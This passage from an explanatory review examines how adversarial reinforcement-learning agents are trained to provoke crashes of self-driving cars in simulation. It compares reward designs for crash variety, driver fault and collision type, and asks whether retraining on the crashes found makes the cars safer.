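- if the vehicles are moving sideways relative to each other, minus a third of the difference in sideways speed
- if they are getting closer in the same lane, 1 / (1 + distance)

After a crash, the agent also receives a bonus equal to a tenth of the rewards it collected during the run. If it collected a negative adversarial reward at any step, only the driving-quality rewards count towards the bonus.

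The driving reward should discourage pure ramming, because the adversary loses points when it slows sharply in front of the tested car. The trained adversaries caused a crash in 95% of runs on average, compared with 39% for a vehicle that chose its manoeuvres at random. In one common pattern, both vehicles changed lanes at the same time. In another, the adversary moved into the tested car's lane, and the tested car did not slow down in time.

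Doreste and colleagues did not train an adversary without the driving reward, so it is unclear whether that reward made these crashes any fairer. The size of the rewards also raises doubts, because an agent that maximised their undiscounted sum would do better to drive well and never crash. If both vehicles drove at top speed in the right-hand lane for all 30 steps, the adversary would earn close to 30 points. A crash after three steps, about as long as runs with trained adversaries lasted, can earn at most 6.6. The trained agents crashed anyway, probably because the learning program discounts later rewards. If so, the discount factor partly determines how much good driving the adversary gives up for a crash.

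### Why a trained agent repeats itself

Suppose that making a vehicle cut in causes a crash 90% of the time and sending a pedestrian into the road causes one 80% of the time. An agent rewarded for crashes will choose the cut-in every time. The hundredth identical crash earns as much reward as the first, so the reward never favors trying the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian would reveal a different defect.

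Training makes this worse. As the agent chooses the cut-in more often, its replay memory fills with cut-ins, leaving fewer recent examples for estimating the value of other actions. After training, when random exploration is switched off, the agent's crashes differ only because the starting conditions vary or the driving system and simulator behave differently.

In *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020) used a variant of deep Q-learning to train one car to hit another. Without reward terms that kept it near a planned route, the attacking car learned to drive in circles at top speed and block the road. Gupta and colleagues note that this behavior would produce many hits but less varied data, so they kept the terms.

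A reward for new kinds of crash is hard to combine with Q-learning. Once the agent has found a crash, the same crash is no longer new, so the same action in the same state receives a lower reward. The state usually does not include the list of earlier crashes, so it lacks the information needed to account for this change. The agent's replay memory also still contains the old, higher rewards.

### Rewarding crashes that differ

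Corso and colleagues also tried a reward for difference. Their program divides each path into n segments and finds the centre of each one. The difference between two paths is the average distance between corresponding centres:

D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) Σ ‖c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢ‖

The reward for a failure is proportional to its average difference from failures the program has already found. They tested it with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing, and counted a failure whenever two of them came too close, with a limit of half a metre. Each search returned 25 failures:

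| Kind of failure | Original reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the front car | 25 | 15 |
| Front car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car gets too close to the front car | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, the search repeatedly found a pedestrian approaching a car that had already stopped. The new reward has no term for fault, but ten of the 25 failures found with it may reveal weaknesses in how the cars drive. The pedestrian was still responsible for most of the 25, so rewarding variety alone does not remove the less useful crashes.

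Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, combined rewards for fault and difference. They trained 100 agents one after another, each controlling a vehicle or a pedestrian, and kept a collection of up to 15 crashes. For a new crash S, an agent receives

(ε′/K) Σ D(S, Sᵢ) + ε × P

where the Sᵢ are the crashes in the collection, K is the size of the collection, P measures the tested car's fault, and ε and ε′ are weights. When the collection is full, the program removes the crash that differs least from the rest. It updates the collection after training an agent, so the reward stays the same while each agent learns. This avoids the problem of outdated rewards, but at the cost of training many agents.

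The difference D comes from dynamic time warping, which stretches two sequences to line them up before comparing them. For example, the speed sequences (10, 10, 5) and (10, 5) have a difference of zero, because both tens in the first match the single ten in the second. An agent therefore earns little for repeating an attack slightly more slowly. But D combines position in metres with speed in metres per second, so moving an entire path by 10 metres counts as much as changing the speed by 10 m/s throughout.

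Cai and colleagues describe P as the share of moments at which the tested car responded improperly, but their printed formula only checks whether two cars are too close along the road or too close sideways. Two cars in the same lane are always too close sideways, so the formula would reward the agent for following the tested car normally.

The experiments used two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. InterFuser, a neural network, ranked second on CARLA's public leaderboard at the time. BehaviorAgent is a simpler program that comes with the simulator and receives exact information about its surroundings. Each had to turn left across oncoming traffic and drive over a pedestrian crossing.

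The average share of moments classed as improper rose from 1.79% with an ordinary collision reward to 3.55%. In the left turn, about half of the crashes found by the comparison methods revealed a weakness in the tested car, and the new method increased this share. At the crossing, the share was already near 90% with those methods, because a slow pedestrian can rarely run into a fast car. The collected crashes were 29% to 356% more varied than those from the comparison methods.

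Cai and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. The fault reward increased the number of crashes that revealed a weakness, but adding the difference reward reduced it slightly. The difference reward increased variety only moderately, and the collection of earlier crashes increased it more.

In one left turn, the oncoming vehicle had begun to swerve out of the way, but InterFuser kept accelerating at full throttle. It braked only once the other vehicle was in its planned path, when the car was travelling at 8.72 m/s and could not stop in time. BehaviorAgent also reacts only when something occupies the next points on its route. Both systems crashed because they failed to predict where the other vehicle was going, which gives developers a specific problem to work on.

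This also shows why different paths are an imperfect measure of variety. The collection might contain 15 left-turn crashes that have very different paths but the same cause, the car's inability to predict traffic, so a single repair could prevent them all. Counting defects requires finding the cause of each crash, which none of these rewards does.

### Choosing the kind of crash in advance

A tester can count types of collision instead of measuring differences between paths. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first search for conflicts, which they treat as an intermediate step towards a collision, then modify those scenarios until the car crashes. On Apollo, their method found up to 12 types of collision in one run, twice as many as the best earlier methods. They argue that searches guided only by closeness to a collision leave many other hazardous situations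 unexplored.

*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the tester choose the type of collision. It does not use reinforcement learning. The tester gives it a recorded traffic scene, one of five collision types and the time until impact. A neural network predicts where the two vehicles should be relative to each other when they collide, and a planner calculates a smooth path that brings the attacking vehicle to that position.

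The five types are rear-end, lane-change, head-on, junction-crossing and left-turn collisions. The system produced a collision for 81% of requests, compared with 25% for the best alternative. In 81% of these collisions, the angle between the vehicles matched the requested type. The tester therefore gets the requested type of crash about two-thirds of the time, without having to design a reward for variety.

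The type of a crash does not show whether it was avoidable. Chen, Kung and colleagues also ran their scenarios with three planners that could react to the attacking vehicle, and these crashed in only 29%, 30% and 39% of cases on average. In the rear-end scenarios, a planner called PDM crashed 76% of the time and a simple rule-based planner only 18%. If both faced the same scenarios, the simpler planner avoided PDM's crash in at least 58% of them. Rerunning a crash with another planner is therefore a useful test of avoidability, although a crash that no available planner prevents may still be avoidable.

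### Whether training on the crashes makes a car safer

The strongest evidence that a crash was worth finding would be that fixing its cause makes the car safer in traffic that was not used to develop the fix. Many studies do not test this.

Doreste and colleagues continued training their highway driver against the most successful adversary. They did this ten times, and none of the ten retrained drivers crashed in testing. The earlier crashes were therefore largely avoidable. But the drivers avoided crashing by slowing to the minimum speed of 20 m/s, and they faced only the adversary they had trained against. Doreste and colleagues acknowledge that driving slowly for no reason would reduce driving quality, and suggest a smaller collision penalty as a possible compromise.

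*ARC* (2021) shows why the choice of test matters. It trained highway driving policies against adversaries, then tested them in ordinary driving and against five new adversaries. One version had adapted so closely to its training adversary that it failed both tests. But tuning an initially vulnerable policy against adversaries made it significantly more robust to such attacks.

Gupta and colleagues tested their defending car in traffic it had not met in training. They first trained it alone on an empty 1.4-kilometre route, then continued training copies of it against the attacking car. The table shows how often each version completed 95% of the route in 100 attempts:

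| Traffic | Trained alone | 243,000 episodes with adversary | 353,000 episodes with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 moving vehicles in the town | 23% | 49% | 61% |
| 5 stationary vehicles on the route | 4% | 12% | 22% |

These are large improvements in new conditions, and all versions still completed the empty route every time. But the original car had never encountered another vehicle, so almost any experience of traffic might have helped. For a fair comparison, another copy would need the same amount of extra training among ordinary vehicles. Even the best version failed to reach the 95% mark in 39% of attempts in moving traffic, so it is also unclear whether a competent driving system would benefit as much.

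The attacking car hit the original version of the defending car in 22% of attempts and the two later versions in 34% and 28%. Gupta and colleagues explain that the attacker had also improved by training against those later versions. In this study, the defending car got better at driving in ordinary traffic but not at avoiding the attacker.

Chen, Kung and colleagues used their generated crashes to adjust the PDM planner. They tried different combinations of its settings, such as its minimum distance from other vehicles, and kept the best. The resulting crash rates were:

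| Collision type | Default settings | Settings chosen with their scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Head-on | 43.4% | 40.0% |
| Rear-end | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| Junction crossing | 14.9% | 12.5% |
| Left turn | 27.8% | 20.8% |

Only the improvement in left turns is substantial. Scenarios from the best alternative generator led to crash rates within 0.6 percentage points of these for every type, so greater control over the kind of crash brought no clear benefit here. The study measured these rates on generated crash scenarios, so the results don't show whether the adjusted planner would be safer in ordinary traffic.

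*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tested driving policies trained against an adversary, some with an added preference-learning component and some without. Under four kinds of attack, including attacks from other methods, the policies with the component crashed in 20% to 32% of runs, and those without it in 28% to 42%. In replayed traffic, the policies with the component crashed slightly more often, 18.7% compared with 16.0%, though the difference is within the reported variation. The component helped the policies survive attacks, including unfamiliar ones, but there is no sign that it made them safer in replayed traffic.
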